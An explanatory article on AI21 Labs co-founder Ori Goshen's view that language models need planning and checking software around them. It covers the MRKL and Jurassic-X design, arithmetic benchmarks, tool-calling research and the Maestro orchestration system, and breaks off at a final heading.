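# Ori Goshen on AGI Hype and the Limits of Scaling Language Models

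## Who is Ori Goshen, and what does he doubt?

Ori Goshen is an Israeli software entrepreneur who co-founded AI21 Labs, an AI company in Tel Aviv, in 2017 and has run it as co-chief executive. His co-founders are Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford University, and Amnon Shashua, a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who also heads the driving-technology company Mobileye. AI21 builds language models and sells them to large companies, along with software built around them. Goshen thinks these models are very useful, but that a company cannot rely on their work unless other programs plan it, check it and take over the parts that models do badly. His statements are narrower than the doubt that bigger models will lead to human-level AI, although people with that doubt often argue in similar terms.

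A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it, and can then answer questions and follow written instructions. Early examples are GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in 2020, and AI21's Jurassic-1 of 2021. They are built with deep learning, the general method of training many-layered neural networks on examples. Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more training data and more computing power. Definitions of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, differ, but a common one is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. A neuro-symbolic system combines neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules, such as a calculator or a database query.

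### Career and the founding of AI21

Goshen grew up in Kfar Saba, near Tel Aviv, and served in the Israeli army's Intelligence Corps, where he met Barak Lenz, later AI21's chief technology officer. In 2007 he joined Fring, a start-up whose app let people make free internet calls from mobile phones. He described this early career in Pitango's *Founder Story* (2025), an interview with a venture capital firm that has backed AI21 from the start. In 2009 he founded Crowdx, which changed direction several times and ended up in data analysis for mobile networks. According to RAISE Summit's *Ori Goshen*, a conference biography, the network automation company Cellwize bought Crowdx.

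Shoham remembers the beginning of AI21 as something of an accident. He had returned to Israel from Stanford and started a programme to train coders from underrepresented communities, and a participant suggested he meet her boyfriend, Goshen. The two then invited Shashua, whom Shoham knew from Stanford. Shoham told the story in *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations*, an April 2026 interview in CTech, the English edition of the Israeli business daily Calcalist.

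Goshen told Pitango that the founders believed deep learning had proved excellent at recognising patterns, but that an AI system also has to reason and understand context. They planned to combine statistical learning with rule-based logic and call the result neurosymbolic AI. Goshen gave that account eight years later, when it also served as a sales pitch, but earlier evidence supports it. When AI21 launched its writing assistant Wordtune in October 2020, Shoham told Fortune (2020) that the company's system, unlike GPT-3, combined a neural language model with an older kind of AI that stores knowledge about words and meanings in a graph.

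"Yoav and Amnon are scientists and I'm not," Goshen said in Walden Catalyst's *Founder Spotlight*, a profile by another investor from about 2022. *MRKL Systems* (2022), AI21's best-known paper on the subject, proposes a design in which a language model works alongside specialised programs. Its 17 authors include Shoham and Shashua but not Goshen. He defends the idea as head of the company that built it, rather than as a contributor to the paper's technical arguments.

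### The record from 2022 to 2025

Goshen's earliest statements concern arithmetic. In 2022 he told the online magazine ISRAEL21c that GPT-3 could manage a simple sum such as 1 plus 2 but would "spit out complete nonsense" if asked to add 1,000 and 1,001, because "language models don't learn arithmetic". AI21's own system would pass the sum to an outside calculator.

Shoham drew a larger conclusion from almost the same example in *Language models that reason*. GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 both added one- and two-digit numbers well, he wrote, but failed at 1,123 plus 5,813. He argued that people learn addition because someone teaches them the principles, and that human reasoning with abstract symbols does not emerge from the statistics that a trained network stores. The example is weak evidence for this claim about what networks can do in principle. A model that adds two-digit numbers correctly without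 any special training has learned something from its examples. Its failure on four digits is consistent both with never being able to learn the rule and with not having learned it yet, and how children learn addition does not settle which is true.

Goshen's tone was warmer in 2023. When AI21 released Jurassic-2 in March, he told VentureBeat that large language models were "magical" and that their achievements continually surprised him. He then said their limitations were the reason for starting AI21, which was meant "to try and bring more reasoning and more semantics into the statistical approach". He repeated the point that people learn basic mathematics from rules. A month later, in CTech's company profile *AI21 Labs*, he spoke of problems that researchers had made little progress on in 20 years and said that "suddenly everything works". He thought the change might be bigger than the mobile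 phone.

In October 2023, Goshen expected more companies to move from trials of the technology to regular use within about six months, and named security, cost and reliability as the obstacles, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI for next-gen cloud* (2023). He also predicted that systems would shift from one all-purpose model to several specialised models, with a layer of software to coordinate them and keep their errors down. That prediction has remained central to his argument.

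Goshen gave his fullest account of the obstacles in a talk at Calcalist's AI conference, which CTech's *Not just another scaled-up model* reported in September 2024. He cited an Amazon report that only 6% of organisations had put generative AI into production, meaning regular working use. He blamed this mainly on unreliability, saying that models hallucinate and make basic logical errors. A model will fail even at multiplication, he said, and present the wrong result as correct. He also complained that models do not explain their answers, that they are inefficient, and that companies hesitate to send them confidential data.

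The founders have used the 6% figure to measure different things. In the talk it is a share of organisations. In March 2025 Goshen told theCUBE, a technology interview programme, that "five, 6%" of generative AI projects reach production. Shoham also gave it as a share of projects, citing Amazon's cloud division, in *Yoav Shoham*, an interview that month with the Israeli business newspaper Globes. The two measures can differ widely. If a hundred companies each tried a hundred projects and launched six, 6% of projects would be in use, but every company would have adopted the technology. A low launch rate is also, on its own, weak evidence that models are unreliable, since companies drop projects over cost, security or lack of need, and Goshen himself lists the first two.

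Goshen then published two signed articles in CTech. In one, *A future beyond models* (December 2024), he wrote that language models alone cannot fully serve organisations because they often lack accuracy, struggle with wider context and, as statistical systems, are "inherently unstable". He recommended compound AI systems, which complete a task with several models, tools and checks instead of one call to one model. He wrote that these systems are not necessarily "smarter" than a single model, but that they handle many-step problems more reliably and give the user more control.

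Goshen's second article, *From hype to maturity*, is a February 2025 report from the World Economic Forum in Davos. It criticizes how the industry uses the word "agent", its term for AI that carries out tasks by itself. Goshen wrote that many products sold as agents were improved automation tools, and that marketing often shaped the definition more than technical progress did. He still expected real agents to arrive and become the backbone of business operations. He judged that the models excel at single tasks but struggle with long sequences of steps where consistency matters. In a keynote at the RAISE Summit later that year, he put their accuracy on single tasks at about 90%, according to a summary by Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs.

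Goshen best summed up his position in a March 2025 interview with theCUBE. He said deep learning, the basis of all large language models, is "a necessary condition, but it's not sufficient" for technology that is both very capable and trustworthy. He explained that AI21's name stands for AI for the 21st century, and that the idea was "to take AI beyond pure deep learning".

Goshen calls deep learning necessary, so he disagrees with critics who want to replace neural networks with something else. He also calls it insufficient. Read literally, this means that no amount of scaling would make a model trustworthy by itself, because a larger network is still only deep learning. His reason is that models are "probabilistic by nature", sometimes brilliant and at other times very stupid. That reason is incomplete, because a model that gave the right answer 9,999 times in 10,000 would still be probabilistic,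 and most businesses would be glad to have it. Goshen also needs a premise about how often models are wrong and whether that rate will fall far enough as they improve, which has to be measured.

Shoham had used the formula before Goshen did. He told VentureBeat around September 2023 that the founders started AI21 because deep learning applied to language, despite its amazing progress, "is not sufficient". He repeated the point to CTech in April 2026, adding that language models are necessary but not sufficient "in terms of reliability".

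### Jamba and the cost of long inputs

In his September 2024 talk, Goshen said that Jamba, AI21's new model, was "not just another scaled-up model" but a new architecture. His complaint in that part of the talk was about long inputs. It had little to do with whether larger models become more intelligent, although the phrase is the one in the talk that sounds most like an attack on scaling.

In Amplify Partners' *How AI21 Labs Builds Frontier Models For The Enterprise, With Ori Goshen* (2025), Goshen said that the transformer, the type of network most language models use, does not scale well to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Transformers date from 2017 and use a step called attention to compare each token with those before it. An input of *n* tokens requires roughly *n*²/2 comparisons, so doubling its length quadruples the number of comparisons. Each pass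 of attention makes about half a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens and about 33 billion for 256,000 tokens, about the length of one long book.

Jamba replaces most of its attention layers with Mamba layers, which read the tokens in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length of the input. A fixed-size summary can lose details, which is a reason to keep some attention layers. Goshen claimed similar quality at much lower cost, but only for certain types of task.

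None of this counts against large models, and AI21 kept building them. Jurassic-1 had 178 billion parameters. A later version of Jamba has 398 billion, of which 94 billion are active for any one token, according to the *AI21 Labs* entry in LabIndex, an anonymous directory of AI companies. Goshen told Pitango in March 2025 that large models had "unlocked incredible capabilities" whose full extent nobody had yet explored. He expected large and small models to coexist, each used for the jobs it suits.

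### Reliability, reasoning and general intelligence

Discussions of this kind easily confuse three logically separate claims: that language models are not dependable enough for companies to use in important work, that they do not reason reliably on their own, and that scaling alone will not produce general intelligence. For example, a model could match human experts on every kind of task when it performs at its best, and so meet some definitions of AGI, but still fail one time in twenty, which is far too often for a bank.

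Goshen presses the claim about dependability hardest. He has made it many times in his own words, in every year from 2023 to 2025. He has also made the claim about reasoning, but he has softened it. In 2022 he said that language models do not learn arithmetic. In 2024 he said that a user who tries multiplication will see failures, which is compatible with many successes. In March 2025 he told theCUBE that newer "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering, could take on more complicated tasks. The problem he described then was inconsistency.

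None of the statements above mentions AGI or predicts what scaling can or cannot eventually achieve. The published descriptions of his longer podcast conversations, including The MAD Podcast's *AI21 Labs* (2023) and one from Slice of Technology, do not list the topic either. When ISRAEL21c asked him in 2022 whether language models might be sentient, or able to feel, he said they are "definitely not even close", but a machine might have general intelligence without sentience, or sentience without general intelligence. According to IsraelTech's *Iran Bombed Their Office, but AI21 Labs Keeps Building AI in Israel*, a newsletter item announcing an interview, he calls fears of an AI doomsday overblown, but someone could believe that and still expect AGI. AI21's own company description, reproduced in Founder Lodge's *AI21 Labs* in 2022, comes closer to the topic with the line that AI is "still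 far from capturing real intelligence", but it does not attribute those words to any person.

It is Shoham who has spoken about AGI directly. *Stop Prompting and Praying*, his contribution to a 2025 Google Cloud report for start-ups, treats AGI as a distraction from what AI can do now, particularly in companies, according to Plushcap's summary. Calling AGI a distraction is not a prediction that it will never come. When Globes asked him about the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Shoham called it "a very open question" whether machines can compete with human intelligence. He said that nobody really knows, and he was more worried that AI is too dumb.

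Shoham, the more outspoken of the two founders, does have a theory of what models lack. He told CTech in 2026 that understanding requires a compact procedure that works across problems. By his account, a person who has memorised products does not understand multiplication, and a system that mixes correct answers with nonsense does not understand its subject. He also believes that researchers will eventually combine statistical methods with symbolic ones. Yet he is far from saying that AI has reached its ceiling. In the same interview he said that the present hype might prove "insufficient" over the next decade.

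### A view with a product attached

Goshen has a financial interest in being right. In March 2025 AI21 announced Maestro, a system that plans and checks the work of language models, including those of its competitors. Its value to customers depends on models being unreliable without it. AI21 also had too little money to win a race to build larger models. It had raised $336 million by then, while OpenAI and its rival Anthropic raise billions each year. Goshen's interest grew in May 2026, when AI21 cut more than 60% of its staff and bet its future on Maestro, according to reports collected on CTech's *AI21 Labs* news page.

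Some of the founders' claims do change with the product they are selling. Shoham told Globes that customers of Jamba saw "almost zero errors", then said, when the conversation turned to Maestro, that models will always be inaccurate to some degree. But commercial interest does not explain all of their claims. AI21 was combining language models with other kinds of AI in 2020, and Goshen was recommending a calculator in 2022, well before the company had Maestro to sell. For most of that time it earned money from language models, which gave it a reason to play down their faults. Goshen's commercial motive is a good reason to check his figures, as with the 6%, but it does not show that he is wrong about how often models fail.

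## How did MRKL and Jurassic-X combine a language model with other programs?

The calculator that Goshen recommended in 2022 was one part of a design that AI21 called a MRKL system (short for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language, and pronounced "miracle"). AI21 announced the design in April 2022 together with Jurassic-X, its own implementation, built on the language model Jurassic-1. Two weeks later, *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) explained the reasoning behind the design and tested one part of it, the link between a language model and a calculator.

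### Four limits of language models

Karpas and colleagues found four limits in the language models of the time, including a lack of current information. The models learned only from text that existed before their training ended, so they could not give the current exchange rate or even the date. They also lacked private information, such as a company's client list, and were bad at some kinds of reasoning, such as the four-digit additions that Shoham used as his example.

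The remaining limit was cost, which the paper calls "model explosion". In 2022 a general model usually did a particular job worse than a copy fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of that job. A fine-tuned copy is less versatile, so a company with fifty jobs might need fifty copies of a huge model. Some laboratories instead trained one model on a hundred or more jobs together. But training it later on one more job would make it worse at the others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, unless they retrained it on the whole set.

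A model working alone will always lack some information, since no amount of scaling can put next month's share prices into a network trained today. Weak reasoning and the cost of fine-tuning were limits of the models of 2022, and better models could change them. Karpas and colleagues expected longer training, better data and larger models to improve arithmetic, but wrote that models "will not reach the robustness of an HP calculator from the 1970s". This prediction is about reliability, so a model could become very good at arithmetic without refuting it. The researchers took no firm position on which other kinds of computation belong outside the network.

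### From question to answer

A MRKL system consists of a set of modules and a router that sends each request to the module best suited to it. Some modules are neural, such as Jurassic-1 or a smaller specialised language model, and others are symbolic, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a connection to a database. The router is a trained network much smaller than the main language model.

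Suppose a user writes, "I had a dozen balls and lost three. How many are left?" The router selects the calculator. It then has to turn the question into inputs the calculator accepts, namely the numbers 12 and 3 and the operation subtraction. The calculator returns 9, and the language model can put that into a sentence. If no module fits the request, the router passes it to Jurassic-1, which answers as it would on its own.

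Extracting the exact inputs, or arguments, is the difficult step. A neural module accepts almost any text, but a calculator needs precise numbers and an operation, and people can describe a subtraction in many ways. For example, "I lost one ball" and "one ball was taken from me" both mean subtracting one, but recognizing this requires some knowledge of the world.

Shoham told Kahn and Vanian (2022), in *What an A.I. ‘Miracle’ says about the future of business technology*, that Jurassic-X had 55 specialised modules at launch. For general factual questions, one component found relevant Wikipedia articles, another picked out the useful passages, and Jurassic-1 answered using those passages as input, according to *Neural Nets + Rules = Truer Text* in the AI newsletter The Batch. The router could also reword a request to suit a module.

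AI21 used this arrangement to address model explosion. Developers could add a module without changing the others, and had to retrain only the router, which takes little compute. The arrangement also made some answers easier to check, because a user could see that a figure came from the calculator.

AI21 demonstrated the system by asking which green energy company's share price had risen most the previous month, a question that no single module could answer. Plushcap's *Jurassic-X* summarises the steps. The system gets a list of green energy companies from Wikipedia, the dates of the previous month from a calendar, and the share prices on those dates from a database. A calculator then finds the largest increase, and a language model writes the answer.

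Suppose one company's shares rose from $40 to $46 and another's from $200 to $220. The second rose by more dollars, but the first rose by a larger percentage (15% versus 10%). The calculator can work out either comparison correctly, but another part of the system has to decide which one the user meant, and it may choose wrongly. Errors also accumulate along the chain. If each of the five steps went right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the final answer would be right only about 90% of the time.

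Karpas and colleagues did not explain how the router chooses among modules or splits up a question like this one. They left routing for a separate discussion, and their experiments did not test it. It is also unclear how many people used the system. VentureBeat reported at the launch that Jurassic-X was available on AI21's developer platform, but the paper, dated two weeks later, says that a few partners were piloting it and that developers would get it soon.

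### The arithmetic tests

The experiments tested whether a language model could reliably read an arithmetic question and pass the right numbers and operation to a calculator. Karpas and colleagues used a version of Jurassic-1 with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the full model. They trained it by prompt tuning, which leaves the network's parameters unchanged. Training adjusted only ten artificial tokens placed before every question. They generated the questions from templates such as "How much is 58 plus 12?" and made sure no problem appeared in both training and testing.

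In the best-known result, AI21's system trained only on one-digit additions and then scored 100% on additions of up to nine digits. In OpenAI's earlier tests, GPT-3 had scored 25.5% on four-digit additions and 9.3% on five-digit ones. But GPT-3 had to do the addition itself, whereas AI21's system used a calculator, so the system's score measured only whether it sent the calculator the right numbers and operation.

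Copying a nine-digit number correctly is not especially hard for a language model. An appendix to the paper shows that the same model also scored 100% at every length with no tuning and ten worked examples in its prompt. Tuning mattered much more when the questions spelled out the numbers as words. For nine-digit additions written that way, the tuned model scored 98% and the untuned one scored zero.

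The other experiments changed the questions between training and testing:

| Training questions | Test questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers written as words | Numbers written as digits | 98.7% |
| Numbers written as digits | Numbers written as words | 15.6% |
| "How much is A over B?" | "The ratio of A and B is" | 72.7% |
| Single operations only | "How much is the sum of A times B and C?" | 99.6% |
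| Single operations only | "What is the sum of A and the product of B and C?" | 1% |

The last two rows require the same arithmetic, a multiplication followed by an addition, but the system almost always succeeded with one wording and almost never with the other. Karpas and colleagues pointed out that the failing wording nests one opening phrase, "the product of", inside another, "the sum of". The 72.7% is an average over repeated training runs with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, so success with that wording depended largely on luck in training.

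The test sets were also small, with 41 one-digit additions and 50 at each greater length. A system that fails 6% of the time would get 50 out of 50 about one time in twenty. Getting all 441 additions right across the nine lengths is better evidence, but they all used the same wording. AI21 wanted the reliability that a commercial product needs, and a few hundred questions from templates cannot establish that for the questions customers ask.

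The results show that the link between the neural and symbolic parts has the weaknesses of a neural network, because it is one. It handles questions like those in its training very well but can fail badly on unfamiliar ones. When it fails, the calculator can't detect the error and returns an exact answer to the wrong calculation. Adding a calculator therefore moves the risk of error from doing the calculation to understanding the question. This helps a lot with nine-digit multiplication, where the calculation is the hard part, but only a little with a confusing word problem that has easy numbers.

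AI21 addressed the problem by training the model on more varied examples. The model scored above 99% when it was trained and tested on the same kinds of single-operation questions. But developers have to anticipate the kinds of questions users will ask, and do so again for every new module.

### The language model takes over from the router

Within about a year, other researchers found ways to do without the separate router. In October 2022 a team from Princeton University and Google introduced ReAct, a method of prompting a language model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searching Wikipedia. The model receives the result of each action before choosing the next. In February 2023 researchers at Meta introduced Toolformer, a model trained to call a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and other tools. They inserted possible calls into ordinary text, kept those whose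 results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the resulting text.

OpenAI made the idea a standard product feature in June 2023 under the name function calling. A developer describes the available programs in writing, and when appropriate, the model replies with a program's name and arguments. The developer's software runs the program and returns the result to the model.

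For a while, AI21's name "MRKL" stayed in use for designs without a separate router. LangChain Contrib's *langchain_contrib.chains.mrkl package*, an add-on to a popular library for building AI applications, includes a "MRKL" prompt with a list of tools and an instruction for the language model to reply with the name of one tool and its input. The online course Learn Prompting explains MRKL in a similar way, with a model that writes a database query in the middle of its answer. In both cases, a single general model chooses the tool and extracts the arguments.

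With this approach, adding a tool takes a written description instead of a new round of training, and a large general model was trained on far more ways of phrasing a question than AI21's templates contained. The approach also blurs the line between the model and its surroundings, which Goshen's argument depends on. The calculator is still a separate program, but deep learning now controls when it is used.

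AI21's broader idea, that a useful system is a language model plus other programs, is now standard engineering practice. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a language model with a "harness" of tools, memory and other resources, running in a loop of planning, acting and checking. As Karpas and colleagues predicted, models still need other programs to get current and private information.

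Their worry about model explosion applies less today. Feng and colleagues describe current models as having general abilities that carry over to many tasks, and developers can steer the models with instructions and relevant documents. Fine-tuning is still useful, but a company no longer needs a separately tuned copy of a huge model for each job.

### Arithmetic without tools

Models now do arithmetic far better than GPT-3 did, especially when they can write out their working. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, gave eight leading models 500 problems of each kind, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, and told them not to use a calculator or any other program. The best performer was OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model that the company has since replaced with stronger ones:

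| GPT-5 without tools | Maximal reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 98.4% | 76.6% |
| Multiplication | 97.8% | 14.2% |
| Division | 91.4% | 6.6% |
| Average tokens per multiplication | 8,749 | 21 |

At the maximal setting, GPT-5 wrote as much text as a long magazine article to multiply two numbers. Most of the other models did much worse even with reasoning, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 42.2% of the multiplications right. Kreitner and colleagues treat GPT-5's and Gemini's scores as upper bounds because they could not rule out that the companies' systems had used a tool anyway.

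Karpas and colleagues wrote about robustness, and by that standard their prediction about the 1970s calculator was still right in 2025. Within its range, a calculator gives the correct answer every time, almost instantly and at almost no cost, while GPT-5 got 11 of 500 multiplications wrong after thousands of tokens of work. The calculator's range was limited, though. The HP-35 of 1972 displayed ten digits, so it could not have given many of the 15-digit answers in this test. Newer models may well make fewer errors, but showing that they match a calculator would take a very large test, and a calculator would still be much cheaper to use.

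The limit is lower when models must answer immediately, without written working. Most then get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right, but even frontier models can't do five-digit multiplication, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy depends strongly on the product of the total number of digits and the number of nonzero digits. A calculator's accuracy doesn't decline in this way until the numbers have more digits than it can handle.

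Small models fail much earlier, but their errors are not always random. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five open models of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters on almost 17,000 multiplications of up to three digits by four. The models had to answer immediately and scored between 25% and 61%. When Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B gave a wrong answer, it was off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The other models showed this pattern weakly or not at all. Qwen's mistakes look like those of a network that has learned part of a method for multiplying, and are very different from the "complete nonsense" that Goshen described in 2022.

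*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports an experiment on whether a network can learn the whole method of addition from examples. Researchers gave small networks an external memory to read and write, and trained them on worked examples of five-digit addition. Networks of two types, Mamba and the older LSTM, then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. The memory only stored symbols, and the network carried out the addition itself. This counts against Shoham's view that a trained network cannot acquire the rules of arithmetic from examples. It also gives Goshen some support, since the networks needed the external memory to apply the rules to numbers that long.

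Karpas and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2022, that certain reasoning is "beyond the reach of the neural approach" and that mathematics was only a small part of it. That claim has not held up, since language models have recently resolved open research problems in mathematics, as Bolton and colleagues note in their introduction. Failure at exact calculation with long numbers was an unusually poor predictor of what else these networks would fail at.

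### Choosing when to use a tool

A calculator only helps if the model calls it at the right time and with the right input. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tested this on multiplication with six open models. For four of them, the calculator corrected nearly every answer that the model had got wrong without it and almost never made a correct one wrong. But Meta's Llama 3.2 gained nothing from it, and 166 of its correct answers became wrong. Calculators multiply correctly, so the model presumably sent it the wrong input or misused the result. AI21's system had the same weakness in 2022.

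When using the calculator was optional, most models called it too often, and two used it for every question. Unnecessary calls waste time and money but do little harm to accuracy. More seriously, a model from the French company Mistral failed to use the calculator in most of the cases where it would have helped.

Deciding when to use a tool is difficult partly because one model may reliably solve a problem that another gets wrong. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) therefore judged each model against its own abilities, and still found a mismatch between when models needed a calculator or search engine and when they called one. AI21 avoided this problem with a crude but safe rule that sent all arithmetic to the calculator.

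The network may already contain the information needed for a better choice. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a probe, a small program trained to read a model's internal state and predict whether it needs a tool. Depending on the prediction, the system starts the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question". Developers can adjust the probe to trade some accuracy for fewer calls. The probe does part of the job of AI21's router, with the advantage that it can account for what the particular model can do alone.

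## Why does Goshen want a planning system around the model, and has it worked?

AI21's 2022 MRKL design mainly had to pick the right program for a question. By late 2024 Goshen had turned to longer tasks, such as preparing a bank's financial reports, where one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. He argued for planning and checking software in his December 2024 article *A future beyond models*, and developed the argument in an interview and a keynote in 2025.

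### Against "prompt and pray"

In the article, Goshen attributed much of the recent progress in AI to developers no longer expecting a single query to a language model to solve every problem. He recommended compound AI systems, where program logic sets the order in which models, tools and checks run. His simplest example was retrieval-augmented generation, which Jurassic-X had already done with Wikipedia articles. He admitted that such systems are hard to coordinate and that too few people know how to build them.

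Goshen told theCUBE in March 2025 that developers had two ways of controlling the sequence of steps, and he rejected both. In "prompt and pray", the developer writes a prompt, lets a language model run the whole process, and hopes it works. When that proves brittle, developers switch to "static chaining" and code every step by hand. Shoham had used the phrase "prompt and pray" in a Fortune article that February, according to Globes.

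Suppose a company wants to check invoices against its contracts. If a model runs the process, it decides what to look up and when to stop, so it may overlook a clause. A fixed program always finds the contract, then compares the price, then the date, but it fails on an invoice that covers two contracts if the developer did not plan for that case.

Goshen wanted a layer of software that makes a new plan for each task. The developer states the task and the requirements for the result, and the software looks for a way to meet them. He called this "a new contract with AI". In *Accuracy at Scale*, an article for AI21's blog, he proposed "Quality Level Agreements" that would promise customers predictable results at a controlled cost. A company can offer such a promise as a kind of warranty, but how often it keeps it depends on how well its software detects errors.

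### The arithmetic of long tasks

In his keynote at the 2025 RAISE Summit, Goshen gave his 90% figure for single tasks and then warned that errors compound over many steps, according to AI21 Labs' *AI all the work*. If a job has ten steps and each independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For the whole job to succeed 95% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.5% of the time.

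Now suppose a check after each step catches 80% of errors, never rejects a correct result, and allows one retry. The first attempt is right 90% of the time. The check catches eight of the remaining ten percentage points, and the retry fixes 90% of those, which adds 7.2 points. Each step then succeeds 97.2% of the time, and all ten steps succeed about 75% of the time.

Further retries would add little, because most of the remaining failures are errors that the check missed. Even if the system could retry until every step passed the check, the whole job would succeed only about 80% of the time. Reaching 95% through retries would require a check that catches about 95% of errors.

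The same check is worth less when the model is better:

| Each step succeeds | All ten steps, no check | All ten steps, check and one retry |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 75% |
| 95% | 60% | 89% |
| 99% | 90% | 98% |

A model that is right 99% of the time does better without a check than one that is right 90% of the time does with a check. But checking still cuts the better model's failures on the whole job from about 10% to 2%.

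These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. A model that gets every step right in nine jobs out of ten and every step wrong in the tenth is still 90% accurate per step, but it completes 90% of ten-step jobs instead of 35%. Clustering also makes retries less useful, since a model that has misread a contract once will often misread it again. If a retry worked only half the time, the 75% in the example would fall to about 54%.

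Checks can also raise false alarms. If the check wrongly rejected one correct result in ten, the 75% would fall to about 69%, because some retries would replace right answers with wrong ones. AI21 found a related fault in its Maestro software, which can use a language model as a judge. In tests on SWE-bench, where models repair bugs in real software, the judge chose short, tidy repairs over less polished ones that worked, according to Plushcap (2026). Developers can often catch this kind of mistake by running the repaired program, but a bank has no equivalent test for most of a financial report.

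A bigger gap in Goshen's argument is that a model can catch some of its own errors. An agent that runs a command and sees an error message can try another command, which counts in the calculation as a check like any other. The arithmetic is a good argument for catching errors, but it doesn't show that software outside the model should do this.

### How Maestro plans and checks a task

AI21 opened Maestro to business customers in the summer of 2025. Yuval Belfer of AI21 explained a simplified version in a conference talk, AI Engineer's *Real AI Agents Need Planning, Not Just Prompting*. A user might ask for a document with at most ten paragraphs, a formal tone and only positive mentions of the company's brand. Developers usually put all these requirements into one long prompt. Maestro takes them separately so it can check each one.

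Maestro first generates several drafts, from one model or from different ones. It discards the unpromising drafts, checks the others against the requirements, repairs what fails and repeats these steps until a draft meets the requirements or the preset budget runs out. On a more complicated task, a planner compares several routes, which may use different models or search for documents in different ways. A separate execution engine estimates each route's cost, delay and chance of success, and the planner uses these estimates to choose one. At the end, Maestro picks the best result or combines several.

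The user also gets a score for each requirement and a note of any that the result does not meet, according to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors. The note matters because in many businesses a mistake does far less harm if someone knows about it. Goshen told theCUBE that financial firms cannot work with "black boxes" and need to see what happened behind the scenes.

How much a user can trust the scores depends on the requirement. A few lines of code can count paragraphs without error, but judging whether a tone is formal usually takes another language model, which has the weaknesses AI21 found in its judge. The hardest requirement for a financial report is that its statements are true, and no general program can check that.

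By 2026 AI21 was presenting Maestro mainly as a way to tune agents. In an April blog post about agents that research a question and write a long report, the company explained that customers can see how much accuracy they would gain by spending more money or time.

### What AI21 measured

The best-known figures come from AI21's own tests at launch. The company said that Maestro raised the accuracy of some language models by up to 50%, and that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini answered more than 95% of prompts correctly when used with Maestro (SiliconANGLE, *AI21 debuts Maestro AI planning and orchestration system*, 2025).

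AI21 also used IFEval, a public test of how well models follow instructions that a program can verify, such as a length limit. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 85% alone and 91.9% with Maestro, according to Learn Prompting's *AI21 Labs Introduced Maestro*. Maestro therefore removed nearly half of the errors, but the gain in accuracy was much less than 50%, which would be impossible for a model that starts at 85%.

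IFEval suits Maestro well because software can check the benchmark's requirements almost perfectly. For a test closer to its customers' work, AI21 built a dataset from customer data and compared Maestro with a single call to a language model. Belfer reported, without giving figures, that Maestro produced better results but took more time and money.

A single call is also a weak baseline, because a model will often do better if it can make several attempts and choose among them, even without a planner. To show what planning adds, AI21 would have to compare Maestro with the plain model on the same budget. The published results support the claim that extra attempts and checks improve how well a model follows instructions, but they provide little evidence about the ten-step jobs Maestro was built for.

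Belfer's advice was more cautious than Goshen's. He told developers to start with the simplest system that works, which might be a small language model or a model with a few tools, and to add a planner only if the task is too complex for that.

### How reliable are models in 2026?

Models have improved a lot since Goshen complained that they were sometimes brilliant and sometimes very stupid, but they are still inconsistent. Researchers at Google wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 of these questions. They come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants that have different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

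The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants of each question, they averaged only 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored less than 20%.

Given repeated tries, the same five models reached 100%, so they could solve these problems but did not always do so. This supports Goshen's description of models, and also Maestro's method of generating several answers, if something can pick out the right one. That would be hard for many of these questions, because errors in reading pictures made up 73% of the wrong answers, and a judge built on a similar model could misread the same picture.

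The test exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once. They also tested models without tools or other software, so the results don't show how much a system like Maestro would help.

OpenAI's study of how its own researchers use coding agents provides evidence on longer tasks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

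A success rate of 46% would not satisfy Goshen's banks, but the rate of improvement is a problem for his argument. If each task consisted of ten independent steps, accuracy per step would have to rise only from about 86% to 93% to double the success rate from 23% to 46%. Errors compound over many steps, which makes long tasks hard, but it also means that modest improvements in each step greatly raise the success rate. The rise may not reflect ability alone, though, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices may have changed between March and October.

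### Better models or better software?

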